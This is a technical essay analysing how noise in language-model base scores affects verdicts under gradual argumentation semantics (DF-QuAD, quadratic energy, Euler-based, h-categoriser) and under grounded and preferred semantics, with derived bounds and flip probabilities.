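When a base score varies, a semantics may pass the variation on to the claim's final strength in full, shrink it or enlarge it. The verdict may flip or stay the same in each case. A semantics that keeps the final strength almost constant can therefore flip the verdict just as often as one that lets it vary widely.

Potyka's work on convergence provides the basic tool for measuring how strength changes. The slopes, bounds and probabilities below are derived from the formulas of the three semantics unless a source is named.

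### Lipschitz constants

A function has Lipschitz constant λ if its output never changes by more than λ times the change in its input. A constant of 0.5 means the function at least halves every change, and a constant of 3 means it may triple one. Potyka gives separate constants for the aggregation and influence steps. When an argument has several attackers and supporters, he measures the change in input as the largest change in any single strength.

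In the table, n is the number of attackers and supporters and w is the base score of the argument they attack or support. The parameter κ, which Potyka calls conservativeness, divides the aggregate before it affects the argument. The standard versions of DF-QuAD and quadratic energy have κ = 1.

| Step | Function | Where it occurs | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Sum | quadratic energy, Euler-based | n |
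| Aggregation | Product | DF-QuAD | n |
| Aggregation | Top (counts only the strongest attacker and the strongest supporter) | top-based semantics | 2 or n, whichever is smaller |
| Influence | Linear | DF-QuAD | max(w, 1 − w)/κ |
| Influence | Euler-based | Euler-based | 1/4 |
| Influence | p-Max | quadratic energy, with p = 2 | p · max(w, 1 − w)/κ |

An argument's strength can change by at most the product of the semantics' two constants and the largest change in any score. In the transplant case, the claim starts at 0.5 and has four arguments around it. If no score changes by more than 0.05, the aggregate changes by at most 0.20. The claim's strength then changes by at most 0.10 under DF-QuAD, 0.05 under the Euler-based semantics and 0.20 under quadratic energy.

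The ceiling for quadratic energy is twice DF-QuAD's only because its constant is loose. The table allows for a slope of 2 in the function h in its influence step, but h is never steeper than about 0.65. Using 0.65 lowers the ceiling from 0.20 to 0.065, which is below DF-QuAD's. The loose constant was tight enough for Potyka's purpose, which was to guarantee that calculations on cyclic graphs settle, but it would mislead a designer who used the table to choose the least sensitive semantics.

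### Noise in one argument

The slope is the change in the claim's final strength per unit of change in one base score. For small changes in a particular graph, it is more informative than the ceiling. *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (Kampik, Potyka and colleagues, 2024) studies the slope as one of four measures of how much an argument contributes to a claim, and *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) includes it too. Both papers use it to explain results, but it also measures how much of the noise in a score reaches the claim.

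Under DF-QuAD, how far a small change in one supporter's strength moves the claim depends on the other supporters. The supporters' product changes by the change in strength times the shortfalls of the other supporters. The influence step multiplies this by 1 − w if support prevails, or by w if attack does. In the transplant case, P1's only companion is P2, which has a shortfall of 0.40, so the claim moves by 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20 times any small change in P1. The factor for P2 is only 0.05, because P1 has a shortfall of 0.10.

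In a tree, a change in a leaf (an argument with no attackers or supporters) goes through one such multiplication at every level. If every argument above the leaf has a base score of 0.5, each level at least halves the change, because the companions' shortfalls cannot exceed 1. A leaf d levels below the claim therefore moves the claim by at most 0.5^d times its own change, which is a half at depth 1, a quarter at depth 2 and an eighth at depth 3. In ArgLLM's seven-argument graph, no argument has a companion on its own side, so the change in the claim equals these limits. For example, a second-layer leaf that moves by 0.20 moves the claim by 0.05.

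But language models do not score every argument at 0.5, and a higher or lower score weakens this protection. An argument with a base score of 0.9 whose attackers outweigh its supporters passes on 0.9 of any small change in a sole attacker. A neutral claim then halves that change, so 0.45 of the leaf's change reaches the claim, compared with 0.25 when the argument's base score is 0.5.

The damping also limits only the effect of each individual leaf. If every argument has one supporter and one attacker, there are 2ᵈ leaves at depth d, and their maximum effects add up to 2ᵈ × 0.5ᵈ = 1. If every leaf moves by the same amount in the direction that hurts the claim, the claim's strength falls by that amount. Independent noise partly cancels, so at depth 2, noise in the leaves alone gives the claim's strength half the standard deviation of a single leaf. Noise in the middle layer's base scores adds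 to this.

The most influential score in a close case is usually the claim's own. Under DF-QuAD, a small change in the claim's base score changes its final strength by 1 − |a| times as much, where a is the aggregate. That factor is 0.99 in the transplant case, compared with 0.20 for P1. Asking the model to score the claim may improve accuracy, as it did for ArgLLM, but it also adds noise, which carries over almost fully to the final strength when the arguments are closely matched.

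In a tree, it is clear whether raising an argument's score strengthens or weakens the claim, but in other graphs it may not be. Kampik, Potyka and colleagues give an example in which one argument acts on the claim through a supporter and two attackers. Removing the argument raises the claim's strength from about 0.37 to 0.50, which suggests that the argument weakens the claim. But slightly increasing the argument's base score also raises the claim's strength.

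### Noise shared by several arguments

A stricter model tends to lower many scores at once, and the claim's strength can then change more than any single score did. Take a neutral claim with four supporters, all with score s, and no attackers. Under DF-QuAD, its final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − (1 − s)⁴), which has slope 2(1 − s)³. When s is 0.1, a small shift in all four scores changes the claim's strength by 1.46 times that shift. When s is 0.8, the change is only 0.016 times the shift.

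| Movement of the claim per unit of shared shift | Four supporters at 0.1 | Four supporters at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 1.46 | 0.016 |
| Quadratic energy | 1.19 | 0.10 |
| Euler-based | 0.73 | 0.21 |

DF-QuAD is the most sensitive of the three semantics in one column and the least sensitive in the other, so no general ranking by sensitivity can hold without some assumption about where models place their scores. If a model rates most arguments between 0.7 and 0.95, DF-QuAD will produce very steady strengths when all the arguments are on one side. The drawback is that four good arguments will produce nearly the same strength as four excellent ones.

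None of these shifts affects the verdict. A neutral claim with supporters of positive strength and no attackers always ends above 0.5.

### Graphs with cycles

If a system lets a language model decide which arguments attack which others, two arguments may attack each other, as in Dung's example of a quarrel. A change in one argument's score then affects the other's score, which in turn affects the first.

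Let λ be the largest product of aggregation and influence constants for any argument in the graph. Potyka proves that if λ is below 1, repeated updating settles on a single set of final strengths. A short derivation extends his result to noise under DF-QuAD and quadratic energy. Suppose no base score changes by more than ε, λ stays below 1, and the old and new final strengths differ by at most D. Another update leaves either set as it is, because both are final. But the outputs of that update can differ by at most λD on account of the different strengths going in, plus ε on account of the different base scores. Hence

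D ≤ λD + ε, and so D ≤ ε/(1 − λ).

The factor 1/(1 − λ) is 2 when λ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. (The Euler-based semantics needs a larger factor, because it can magnify a change in the base score of a weak argument with strong support.)

The bound is a worst case, but amplification is easy to find. In Dung's quarrel without the charge of terrorism, A and B attack each other and nothing else affects them. If both have a base score of 0.95, both end at about 0.49 under DF-QuAD. If A's base score rises to 0.97, A ends at about 0.62 and B at about 0.36. The change of 0.02 in A's base score moves its final score by about 0.13, more than six times as much, and takes it across a cut-off of 0.5.

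Mutual support is worse because, under DF-QuAD, two arguments that support only each other both end at 1 if their base scores are positive, however small, and at 0 if their base scores are 0. Raising both base scores from 0 to 0.01 therefore moves the arguments from total rejection to total acceptance.

When λ is 1 or more, the strengths may never settle. In Potyka's example, two arguments with base scores 0.9 and 0.1 each attack themselves and support the other. DF-QuAD and quadratic energy both end up alternating between the same two states, so neither gives final strengths on which to base a verdict. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues* (2026) excludes cyclic graphs for this reason and notes that the restriction is common.

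Raising κ cures the jumping in Potyka's example, to 1.9 for DF-QuAD and 2.1 for quadratic energy. It also limits how far any argument can move from its base score, since the movement cannot exceed the influence constant times the largest possible aggregate. He illustrates the cost with an argument that starts at 0.9 and faces attackers of strength 0.9:

| Semantics | One attacker | Ten attackers |
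|---|---|---|
| Quadratic energy, κ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Quadratic energy, κ = 5 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Euler-based | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Potyka calls a semantics open-minded if enough evidence can bring an argument arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. Every convergence guarantee he knew of for cyclic graphs came with a loss of open-mindedness. The same trade-off applies to noise, because a small Lipschitz constant shrinks the effects of both noise and good objections.

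Newer semantics do not always converge either. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) guarantees convergence for one of its rules if a parameter that weights the attackers and supporters is small enough. The parameter must be smaller when arguments have more links. In tests that did not rely on this guarantee, the paper's rules converged on at least 95% of graphs. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Rapberger, Russo and colleagues, 2025) attaches scores to the assumptions behind arguments. Versions of its semantics converged in 90% of synthetic scenarios, compared with about 70% for a baseline that first converted the assumptions into an ordinary argument graph.

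Potyka's remedy is to update the strengths in smaller steps, which stops the jumping in his example without changing κ. He had found no graph on which this continuous version fails to settle, but he could not prove that none exists. Even when the strengths settle, they may not resist noise. In the conflict between A and B, they settle but still magnify a change of 0.02 more than sixfold.

### Smaller movements, same flips

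Consider a neutral claim with one supporter at 0.80 and one attacker at 0.70. The aggregate is 0.10 under all three semantics, but the final strengths differ. If a fresh sample reverses the two scores, the aggregate becomes −0.10:

| Semantics | Supporter 0.80, attacker 0.70 | Supporter 0.70, attacker 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.550 | 0.450 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| Euler-based | 0.517 | 0.484 |

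With one argument on each side, the higher score always decides the verdict, so the verdict changes in exactly the same resamples under all three semantics. The strength moves ten times as far under DF-QuAD as under quadratic energy, but quadratic energy reduces the distance to the cut-off as much as it reduces the effect of the noise.

This qualifies some advice in *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (Civit, Rago and colleagues, 2026). They warn that DF-QuAD may be less robust where preferences are uncertain or noisy, and describe quadratic energy as a good compromise between responsiveness and stability, because under DF-QuAD an attacker or supporter near 1 almost completely determines the strength of the argument it acts on. They are right about strengths, but this gives no reason to expect fewer flips under quadratic energy when a neutral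 claim faces a cut-off of 0.5. The same is true when a system picks the stronger of two options that both start at 0.5, as in their robot-feeding simulation, unless the options' arguments have attackers or supporters of their own.

The same reasoning applies to one of the semantics that Alfano and colleagues propose. They object to summing strengths because, if every argument has strength 1, two attackers and no supporters give the same aggregate, −2, as 1,002 attackers and 1,000 supporters. Their modified quadratic energy scales the aggregate down when the two sides are nearly balanced, which brings the claim's strength closer to its base score. But the scaled aggregate always has the same sign as the original, so every verdict and every flip stays the same for a neutral claim whose arguments have no attackers or supporters of their own.

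Compression does affect flips when the cut-off differs from the claim's base score. With a neutral claim and a cut-off of 0.6, a verdict of "permitted" requires an aggregate above 0.20 under DF-QuAD, 0.50 under quadratic energy and about 0.56 under the Euler-based semantics. Raising the cut-off to require stronger support therefore has very different effects under different semantics.

A claim that starts above 0.5 has a similar effect. The next table shows how large a net attack (an aggregate below zero, with the minus sign removed) brings the claim down to 0.5:

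| Claim's base score | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | Euler-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 3.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.77 | impossible |

The Euler-based column rises so steeply because attacks cannot push a claim's score below w², which exceeds 0.5 once w is above about 0.707. Above that point, variation in the arguments' scores cannot change the verdict, but neither can any objection. ArgLLM's claim about Kepler, which seems to have started at about 0.71, would have been practically immune to attack under this rule, so the only noise that mattered would have been in the model's score for the claim itself.

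In graphs with a second layer, compression can prevent flips even for a neutral claim. Suppose the claim has an attacker at 0.70 and a supporter at 0.75 that has no arguments of its own. The attacker has its own supporter at 0.80 and its own attacker at 0.70. Under DF-QuAD, the attacker's strength rises to 0.73, still below 0.75, so the verdict is "permitted". If the score of the attacker's supporter rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the attacker reaches 0.775 under DF-QuAD and the verdict flips. The attacker reaches only 0.718 under quadratic energy and 0.731 under the Euler-based semantics, so the verdict stands under both. Whether that is a benefit depends on why the score rose. If somebody had found better evidence for the attacker, quadratic energy and the Euler-based semantics would have removed most of its effect.

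### The probability of a flip

Suppose one supporter and one attacker bear on a neutral claim, and each score varies independently around its average, following a normal distribution with variance v. The difference between the scores then has variance 2v. If the average scores are m apart, the verdict flips when noise pushes the difference past zero:

flip probability = Φ(−m/√(2v))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For a margin of 0.1 and a variance of 0.013, √0.026 is about 0.161, so the formula gives Φ(−0.1/0.161), or Φ(−0.62), which is about 27%. A variance of 0.013 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.114 per score, close to the 0.108 in the invented breakdown of model, wording and run variance. The 27% illustrates the formula and is not an estimate for any existing system.

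| Margin | Standard deviation 0.04 | Standard deviation 0.08 | Standard deviation 0.114 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19% | 33% | 38% |
| 0.10 | 4% | 19% | 27% |
| 0.20 | under 0.1% | 4% | 11% |
| 0.30 | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 3% |

Two fresh samples disagree with each other more often than one fresh sample disagrees with the average scores, because either of the two may depart from the average. If the flip probability is p, two samples disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 39% when p is 27%. An experimenter who runs a system twice and counts the changed verdicts is measuring 2p(1 − p).

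With more arguments, the scores differ in how strongly they affect the aggregate. Write c₁, c₂, … for the slopes of the aggregate with respect to each score, and v₁, v₂, … for the variances. The flip probability becomes approximately

Φ(−m/√(c₁²v₁ + c₂²v₂ + …))

When the rule adds strengths, every slope is 1 or −1, and the formula is exact if the noise is normally distributed. Under DF-QuAD, the slope for an argument is the product of (1 − strength) over the other arguments on the same side, and the formula holds only when the noise is small.

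In the transplant case, DF-QuAD's margin is a fifth of the margin under the other two rules, but its slopes are also smaller: 0.40 for P1, 0.10 for P2, and, in absolute value, 0.25 for N1 and 0.20 for N2. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.04, the flip probability is about 32% under DF-QuAD and 27% under the other two.

Adding arguments makes the verdict more stable when the extra arguments lean the same way as the existing ones, but less stable when they are evenly balanced and add mostly noise. This example uses a rule that adds strengths and keeps the variance at 0.013. If five supporters and five attackers together produce the same margin of 0.1, the flip probability rises from 27% to 39%, because ten scores contribute noise instead of two. If each supporter outscores an attacker by 0.1, the margin is 0.5 and the probability falls to 8%.

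Independence is a strong assumption, since the same model usually scores both sides. If the noise in the supporter's and attacker's scores has a correlation of 0.5, part of it cancels, and the 27% drops to 19%. Normality is also only an approximation, because scores must lie between 0 and 1 and models tend to give round numbers, which makes exact ties possible.

### Products and sums in the transplant case

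Lowering P1 from 0.90 to 0.85, as in the earlier sections, flips the verdict only under DF-QuAD. Raising P2 from 0.60 to 0.70 flips it only under quadratic energy and the Euler-based semantics, where the supporters now add up to 1.60 against 1.55 and the verdict changes from "not permitted" to "permitted". Under DF-QuAD, the supporters' product falls to 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03, the aggregate rises to 0.02, and the verdict remains "permitted".

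For each score, the table gives the point at which the verdict changes if the other three stay fixed:

| Argument | Score | DF-QuAD flips to "not permitted" when the score | The other two flip to "permitted" when the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (supports) | 0.90 | falls to 0.875 | rises above 0.95 |
| P2 (supports) | 0.60 | falls to 0.50 | rises above 0.65 |
| N1 (attacks) | 0.80 | rises to 0.84 | falls below 0.75 |
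| N2 (attacks) | 0.75 | rises to 0.80 | falls below 0.70 |

When the rule adds strengths, a change of just over 0.05 in any of the four scores is enough. Under DF-QuAD, the effect depends on which score changes. For example, a fall of 0.025 in P1 has the same effect as a fall of 0.10 in P2.

The difference arises because DF-QuAD, for a neutral claim, in effect adds the strengths after replacing each s with −ln(1 − s). It compares two products of shortfalls, 1 − s, which is equivalent to comparing sums of their logarithms. On this scale, 0.60 counts as 0.92, 0.75 as 1.39, 0.80 as 1.61 and 0.90 as 2.30, so the supporters win by 3.22 to 3.00. The value grows without limit as s approaches 1, and 0.99 counts as 4.61. Lowering P1 from 0.90 to 0.85 reduces the supporters' total by 0.41, while lowering P2 from 0.60 to 0.55 reduces it by only 0.12. DF-QuAD is therefore most sensitive to noise in the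 highest scores.

DF-QuAD's sensitivity to a single very high score also explains why a stricter model can flip its verdict here but not those of the other two rules. If the model scores every argument 0.25 lower, the attackers' product is 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.225 and the supporters' is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. The aggregate is then −0.0025, so the verdict flips to "not permitted". The supporters' case depended on one very high score, and the lower scoring removes most of the extra weight that DF-QuAD gave it.

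### Scores of 1 and exact ties

A score of 1 has a shortfall of 0, so the product for its side is also 0. Once one attacker has strength 1, the other attackers have no effect on the aggregate, and the same is true of supporters. Potyka calls this saturation. If a model is 100% confident in P1, the claim's strength rises to 0.525 under DF-QuAD, P2's score no longer affects the result, and no number of attackers with scores below 1 can reverse the verdict.

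If N1 also reaches 1, both products are 0, the aggregate is 0, and the claim stays at 0.5. Alfano and colleagues point out that this happens with any number of attackers and supporters. One supporter at 1 therefore ties with ten attackers at 1, or with one attacker at 1 and nine at 0.99. Adding the strengths avoids this kind of tie. In the transplant case with P1 and N1 both at 1, the supporters total 1.60 and the attackers 1.75, so the verdict is "not permitted".

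Two published systems give opposite verdicts on a tie, when a claim's strength is exactly 0.5. Freedman and colleagues' system, ArgLLM, labels a claim true if its strength is above 0.5, so a tie makes it false. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) merges arguments from several language models into one tree and predicts "true" if the strength is at least 0.5, so a tie makes the claim true. It also describes ArgLLM's rule as "at least 0.5", which doesn't match the rule Freedman and colleagues use.

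Ties can be common. The scoring model in MArgE assigns each argument one of seven verbal labels, which the system converts to fixed numbers. If a supporter and an attacker each received a label at random, they would tie one time in seven, and a model that used two or three labels more often than the others would produce more ties. ArgLLM can also produce a tie without scoring any arguments. If the model returns "N/A" for both requests for an argument and the claim starts at 0.5, the claim's strength stays at 0.5 and the verdict is "false".

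Scores just below 1 avoid exact ties but leave the verdict very sensitive to small changes. With P1 at 1.00, N1 at 0.99 and the other scores unchanged, the aggregate under DF-QuAD is 0.0025 and the verdict is "permitted". If the model's confidence in P1 drops by one percentage point to 0.99, the aggregate is −0.0015 and the verdict is "not permitted". Civit and colleagues warn about saturation when designers assign scores of exactly 1 and 0 to the most and least preferred arguments. Capping the scores at 0.95 would remove ties between scores of 1, but two opposing arguments at the cap would still cancel, and the remaining arguments would decide the verdict.

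## What the mathematics says about grounded and preferred semantics

Because grounded and preferred semantics use no numbers, noise in the scores can affect the verdict only by changing the list of arguments and attacks. Most small score changes leave the list, and therefore the verdict, unchanged. But a change that adds or removes an attack can alter the status of every argument downstream, without the damping that gradual semantics provide at each level.

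### From scores to attacks

The simplest way to use the scores is to drop every argument or attack that scores below a threshold. In Dung's quarrel, grounded semantics accepts A only because C attacks B. Suppose a language model scores that attack at 0.52, the threshold is 0.50, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. A new score would then fall below the threshold about 34% of the time, leaving A undecided. A model that gives lower scores may cause many attacks to be dropped at once, so two models can produce different graphs from the same arguments.

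Preference-based frameworks instead compare scores with each other. *Acceptability Semantics for Weighted Argumentation Frameworks*, by Amgoud, Ben-Naim and colleagues, describes a version in which an attack fails if its target has a strictly higher base score than the attacker. Grounded or preferred semantics is then applied to the remaining attacks. The outcome depends only on the order of the scores, so lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change it. Two models that rank the arguments identically must also produce the same outcome, which is not true of the gradual semantics. Bradley–Terry strengths could be used directly, without mapping them onto the range from 0 to 1. Civit and colleagues cite evidence that people's numerical ratings contain more sample noise than their orderings. If the same is true of language models, a designer could ask them for comparisons instead of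 numerical scores.

One drawback is that the size of a score no longer matters. An argument that nothing attacks is fully accepted whether it scores 0.99 or 0.01. Cancelling attacks can also hide a conflict. If x attacks a higher-scoring y and y does not attack back, the attack fails and the system accepts both, although they contradict each other. Some frameworks reverse such an attack instead of cancelling it. Civit and colleagues note that each way of turning preferences into attacks has its critics.

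Value-based frameworks, which Trevor Bench-Capon introduced, rank the social values that arguments promote, such as confidentiality or safety. *Weighted argument systems* (Dunne, Hunter and colleagues, 2010) explains that whether an attack succeeds depends on the relative strength of the values promoted by the two arguments, and that some arguments are acceptable under any ranking. A hospital could fix the ranking once, which would remove the noise in the comparisons. The language model would still have to label each argument with the value it promotes, and that label could vary between runs.

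Dunne and colleagues attach weights to attacks. In their example, one argument for buying a house is that it is well located, large enough and affordable. The argument against is that it has subsidence, which would be prohibitively expensive to fix. Each argument attacks the other, and both attacks are strong, but the one from the subsidence argument is much stronger. Their framework lets a system disregard attacks up to a total weight called the inconsistency budget, and results that need a smaller budget are preferable. If the weaker attack weighs 0.3 and the stronger 0.9 (invented figures), accepting the argument against buying needs a budget of only 0.3, while accepting the argument for buying needs 0.9.

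A fixed budget acts as a threshold on total weight, so a budget of exactly 0.3 would be too small in about half of all resamples. Choosing the result that needs the smallest budget is much safer here, because 0.3 and 0.9 are far apart. Dunne and colleagues also describe weights that require no judgement. When arguments are written in formal logic, the weight can measure how far the attacker's claim contradicts the target's premises. A claim that denies one of three premises gets a weight of a third, and one that denies all three gets 1. Repeating the calculation always gives the same number, though a language model could introduce noise when translating ordinary text into logic.

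The last approach treats scores as probabilities. In the method Alfano and colleagues summarise, each argument is present in the graph with a given probability, and every combination of present and absent arguments is one possible graph. The system adds up the probabilities of the results that contain the argument in question. Four uncertain arguments produce 16 possible graphs and twenty produce more than a million, so exact calculation soon requires a lot of computation.

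This route limits the effect of noise in a way the others do not. If the arguments are present independently of one another, the probability of accepting an argument changes linearly with each score. The slope is the probability of acceptance when the scored argument is present minus the probability when it is absent, so it lies between −1 and 1. Changing one score by 0.02 therefore moves that probability by at most 0.02, even in a graph with cycles.

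### A near tie at the top of a chain

Suppose a and b attack each other, b attacks c, and c attacks d. The scores are 0.72 for a, 0.70 for b, 0.60 for c and 0.50 for d. In a preference-based framework, b's attack on a fails because a scores higher, and the other three attacks succeed. Nothing else attacks a, so grounded semantics accepts a and rejects b. It then accepts c, whose only attacker is b, and rejects d.

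If a and b swap scores, a's attack on b fails instead. Grounded semantics then accepts b and d and rejects a and c, so a difference of 0.02 has reversed the status of all four arguments. Preferred semantics gives the same results as grounded semantics in both cases. When all scores differ, every surviving attack runs from a higher-scoring argument to a lower-scoring one, so the attacks cannot form a cycle. We can then work down from the highest score, accepting or rejecting each argument in turn. A near tie therefore produces a definite verdict whichever argument scores higher, and the verdict does not show that the scores were close.

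The scores can change a lot without affecting the result as long as the order holds, for example if a rises to 0.99 and d falls to 0.01. With independent noise of standard deviation 0.05 in each score, the difference between a and b has a standard deviation of about 0.071, so b scores higher than a with probability Φ(−0.02/0.071), or about 39%. If a scored 0.90 and b 0.50, that would happen less than once in 100 million resamples.

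The other comparisons matter less. Whether b outscores c is irrelevant as long as a defeats b. In about 8% of resamples, d outscores c, so c's attack fails and d becomes acceptable. Counting both routes, d changes status in about 43% of resamples. With a at 0.90 and b at 0.50, d still changes status in about 8%.

Noise is more likely to reverse at least one pair in a larger graph. If ten separate pairs each have a gap of 0.10, the chance that at least one reverses is about 56%. Many reversals do not affect the claim's status, so 56% is an upper limit on how often these pairs could change it.

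Comparing scores does not always make a verdict more fragile. The transplant case, for example, can be drawn without supports, with each argument for disclosure and each argument against it attacking each other. P1 has the highest score, 0.90, so no attack on it succeeds. It defeats both N1 and N2, which leaves P2 with no undefeated attacker, and the verdict is "permitted". The verdict can flip only if N1 or N2 scores higher than P1. With a standard deviation of 0.04 per score, it flips in about 4% of resamples, compared with 32% under DF-QuAD and 27% under the other two gradual semantics.

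But in a graph drawn this way, the side with the single highest score always wins, however many arguments oppose it. If P1 faced twenty objections that each averaged 0.89, the average scores would give "permitted". In a fresh sample, at least one objection would score above P1 more than 90% of the time, which would flip the verdict. So averaging each score over many runs before comparing them would usually give the opposite verdict from a single run.

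### The weighted h-categoriser

Amgoud and colleagues define a gradual semantics for graphs with base scores and attacks but no supports, the weighted h-categoriser. An argument's final strength is

base score / (1 + the sum of its attackers' final strengths).

An argument with a base score of 0.60 and one attacker of strength 0.50 ends with a strength of 0.60/1.50 = 0.40. The paper proves that repeated updating settles on a single set of strengths in every graph, including graphs with cycles. The rule also satisfies 13 of the paper's 15 principles, the most any rule can satisfy, because three of the principles are mutually incompatible.

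The table applies it to the four-argument graph without cancelling any attacks. The last column gives the probability that grounded semantics accepts each argument, assuming the scores are independent probabilities that the arguments are present. Every cell shows the result before and after a and b swap scores.

| Argument | Attacks cancelled by score | Weighted h-categoriser | Probability of acceptance |
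|---|---|---|---|
| a | accepted → rejected | 0.490 → 0.470 | 0.216 → 0.196 |
| b | rejected → accepted | 0.470 → 0.490 | 0.196 → 0.216 |
| c | accepted → rejected | 0.408 → 0.403 | 0.180 → 0.168 |
| d | rejected → accepted | 0.355 → 0.356 | 0.259 → 0.265 |

Under the h-categoriser, the effect of the swap shrinks at every step along the chain, from 0.020 for a and b to about 0.005 for c and 0.001 for d. Mutual attack does not magnify noise either. When two arguments attack only each other, raising one base score from 0.95 to 0.97 moves that argument's strength by about 0.015. Under DF-QuAD, the same change moves it by about 0.13.

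A system still has to turn these h-categoriser strengths into a verdict. If it picks the stronger of a and b, its verdict flips exactly as often as the preference-based framework's, because the difference between their final strengths equals the difference between their base scores. If it accepts c whenever c's strength exceeds 0.40, the swap between a and b does not change the verdict, but noise in c's own base score often does. With a standard deviation of 0.05 in every base score, c's strength falls below 0.40 in about 41% of resamples, but below 0.30 in only about 0.1%, so a cut-off of 0.30 would give a much more stable verdict.

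### Requiring a clear gap

A designer can make the preference-based approach more cautious by cancelling an attack only when the target's score exceeds the attacker's by more than a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, a and b still attack each other at the original scores. Grounded semantics then leaves all four arguments undecided, because nothing settles the conflict between a and b, and c and d both depend on the outcome. Preferred semantics returns two sets, {a, c} and {b, d}.

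The next table shows the outcome of the conflict between a and b when both scores have a standard deviation of 0.05. The last two columns compare two independent runs.

| Tolerance | a wins | b wins | Undecided | Runs reach opposite decisions | Runs differ in any way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 39% | 0% | 48% | 48% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 16% | 50% | 11% | 61% |
| 0.10 | 13% | 4% | 83% | 1% | 30% |
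| 0.15 | 3% | 1% | 96% | under 0.1% | 8% |

A tolerance of 0.05 greatly reduces reversals, but the two runs differ more often than before if "undecided" counts as a different answer, because many samples now fall on either side of the new boundary between deciding and not deciding. Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens to undecided cases. If they go to a doctor, a verdict of "permitted" in one run and a referral in the other may do less harm than opposite instructions.

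In a clear case, with a at 0.90 and b at 0.50, a tolerance of 0.15 almost never prevents a decision. In a moderately clear case, with an average gap of 0.20, the same tolerance leaves about 24% of resamples undecided to prevent a reversal that would otherwise occur in about 0.2%.

When only one argument attacks the other, a tolerance shifts the boundary between acceptance and rejection in the attacker's favour but does not create an undecided zone. Suppose x attacks y, y does not attack back, and nothing else attacks either of them. Without a tolerance, grounded semantics accepts y if it scores higher than x. With a tolerance of 0.10, it accepts y only if y scores more than 0.10 higher, and otherwise rejects it. If y's average lead is exactly 0.10, its status changes between accepted and rejected in about half of all resamples. A designer who wants "undecided" for such pairs has to add a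 rule, such as making every close attack mutual.

Tolerance can also bring back cycles, since an attack may now succeed against a slightly higher-scoring target. Take three arguments that attack one another in a ring and score 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72. With no tolerance, two of the three attacks fail and the semantics settles every argument. With a tolerance of 0.05, all three attacks succeed, and neither grounded nor preferred semantics accepts anything. (Abstention bands apply a similar idea to final strengths in gradual semantics.)

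### Sceptical and credulous acceptance

When preferred semantics returns several sets, an argument is sceptically accepted if it belongs to all of them and credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one. In the house example of Dunne and colleagues with the weights removed, both arguments are credulously accepted, neither is sceptically accepted, and the grounded set is empty.

In the four-argument graph with a tolerance of 0.05, sceptical acceptance accepts nothing, as grounded semantics does. Credulous acceptance accepts all four arguments, including a and b, which attack each other. Each is part of a position that somebody could defend, but a system that needs to act must still choose among those positions. If a tie-breaking rule picks the set with the higher-scoring arguments, the verdict again depends on the fragile comparison.

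Sceptical acceptance can decide cases that grounded semantics leaves open. Suppose a also attacks c, so that both of the closely matched arguments attack it. The preferred sets are then {a, d} and {b, d}. Since d belongs to both, it is sceptically accepted. Grounded semantics leaves d undecided because it accepts neither a nor b, and so cannot reject c. In medicine, two incompatible explanations of a symptom may be almost equally plausible but both rule out the same operation. A doctor can then reject the operation without knowing which explanation is right.

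The extra decisions require more computation. Dunne and colleagues give a method for computing the grounded result whose running time grows only moderately with the size of the graph. Credulous acceptance under preferred semantics is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large graphs. Sceptical acceptance is in a class thought to be even harder. Any of these calculations would be trivial for the seven arguments in ArgLLM's deeper graph.

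### Which link changes matter

The principle-based approach compares semantics by general properties instead of by their results on chosen examples. Van der Torre and Vesic (2017) accept that examples can be insightful but argue that more systematic comparison is needed. The properties useful for studying score noise describe what happens when a link appears or disappears.

*A Principle-based Robustness Analysis of Admissibility-based Argumentation Semantics* (Rienstra, Sakama and colleagues, 2020) classifies seven semantics by two kinds of principle. Persistence principles concern whether an existing result survives a change, and monotonicity principles concern whether the change creates new results. The distinction matters for preferred semantics because an old set may survive while a new one appears beside it.

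Amgoud and Vesic (2020) prove in *Dung's semantics satisfy attack removal monotonicity* that removing an attack never worsens the status of its target under grounded or preferred semantics. They rank status on four levels. Arguments that belong to every set the semantics returns rank highest, followed by those that belong to only some. An argument that belongs to no returned set ranks third if none of those sets attacks it, and last if at least one does. The guarantee covers only the target of the removed attack. In Dung's quarrel, removing C's attack on B helps B but harms A.

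Their proof depends on two results that show which changes leave a whole outcome intact. (For preferred semantics, each applies to one returned set at a time.)

- If an argument is rejected, adding more attacks on it preserves the outcome.
- If an argument is accepted, removing attacks on it preserves the outcome.

In the four-argument graph with the original scores, a and c are accepted and b and d are rejected. Removing b's attack on c would therefore not change the verdicts, which is why the comparison between b and c did not matter. Adding any number of attacks on b or d would not change them either. Neither result covers the swap between a and b, which adds an attack on a, an accepted argument, and removes the attack that kept b rejected.

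A designer could use these results to choose which scores to sample repeatedly. The first candidates are the scores behind attacks from accepted arguments on rejected ones, especially where the target has no other accepted attacker, and behind cancelled attacks on accepted arguments. If the two scores behind one of these attacks are close, they are worth sampling more. In this example, more samples of the scores for b and c would be wasted unless b's score first overtook a's.

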